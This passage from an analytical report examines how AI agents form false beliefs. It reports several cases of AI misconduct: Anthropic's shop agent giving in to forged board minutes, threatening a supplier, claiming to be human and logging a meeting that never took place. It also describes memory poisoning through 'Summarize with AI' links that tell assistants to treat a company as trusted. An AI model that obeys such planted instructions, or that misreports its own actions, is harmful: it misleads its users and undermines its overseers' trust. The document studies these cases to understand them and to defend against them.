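Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context filled up, which made it easier to lose track of goals and safeguards. Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to its users. The explanation fits what Geng and colleagues found in long conversations, but so do others. The agents may have treated each further mention of the board as more evidence for it, as an improvement operator would. Or they may have still believed the minutes were forged but given in under pressure. The agents would have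 given away the snacks in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the outcome which revision rule failed, or whether any did. To test the first explanation, the operators could show the same documents to fresh copies of the agents with a short history. If the copies also gave in, a full context could not be the whole cause.

These manipulations were easy to detect because the journalists carried them out in a shared channel and Stern could read the agents' private conversation. A real fraudster would not have told anyone. The article mentions no reversal of the second giveaway before Andon Labs shut the agent down.

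### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Unlike the testers at Anthropic and the newspaper, the companies that Microsoft (2026) reported on in February had no permission from users to manipulate their AI assistants. These companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some of the links also arrived by email. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

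Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests contained whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI systems' memory.

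These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or how many later recommendations changed. Its picture of a poisoned memory comes from a demonstration with a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. It also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The evidence shows that companies try to plant lasting preferences in deployed assistants, but not how often they succeed.

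Experts give different accounts of how common the practice is. Microsoft thinks the number and variety of examples suggest that it is already widespread. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. Both may be right, since Microsoft's examples were marketing by legitimate firms and Kasabji is talking about attackers.

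According to Microsoft, a poisoned assistant treats the planted text as the user's own legitimate preference. The text arrives where the user normally types, so the system would record the user as its source, which defeats a simple cap on trust by source. The attackers in Dash and colleagues' benchmark could not impersonate the user, so its success rates do not cover this kind of attack.

These requests also blur the distinction between beliefs and instructions. "Recommend this company first" is an instruction, but "This company is a trusted source" is a claim about the reliability of everything the company publishes, so it may do more damage. In the earlier log-odds arithmetic, raising a source's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 makes each of its messages count more than five times as much. The company could then change the assistant's beliefs on subjects outside the original request. Microsoft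 points out that many of the websites carry comments and forums, so an assistant that trusts a site may also trust strangers who post there.

Microsoft advises security teams to look for affected users by searching email, messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that an attempt reached someone, but the search would miss a request worded differently. Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete entries they do not recognise. This depends on users remembering what they saved, because a planted preference can look just like one they asked the assistant to save months ago.

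### False beliefs that nobody planted

An agent can also form false beliefs when no one is manipulating it. On 31 March 2025, the shop agent at Anthropic described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional address in person to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

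The agent recovered through another false belief. It recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. At this meeting, it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the employees and stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know exactly what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

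More recent agents also forget things without any manipulation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy that it had written and then forgotten. If the employee had spent those weeks arguing that no such policy existed, the lapse would have looked like successful manipulation. To tell forgetting from manipulation, an operator would need a log of when the policy last reached the model and which messages arrived after that.
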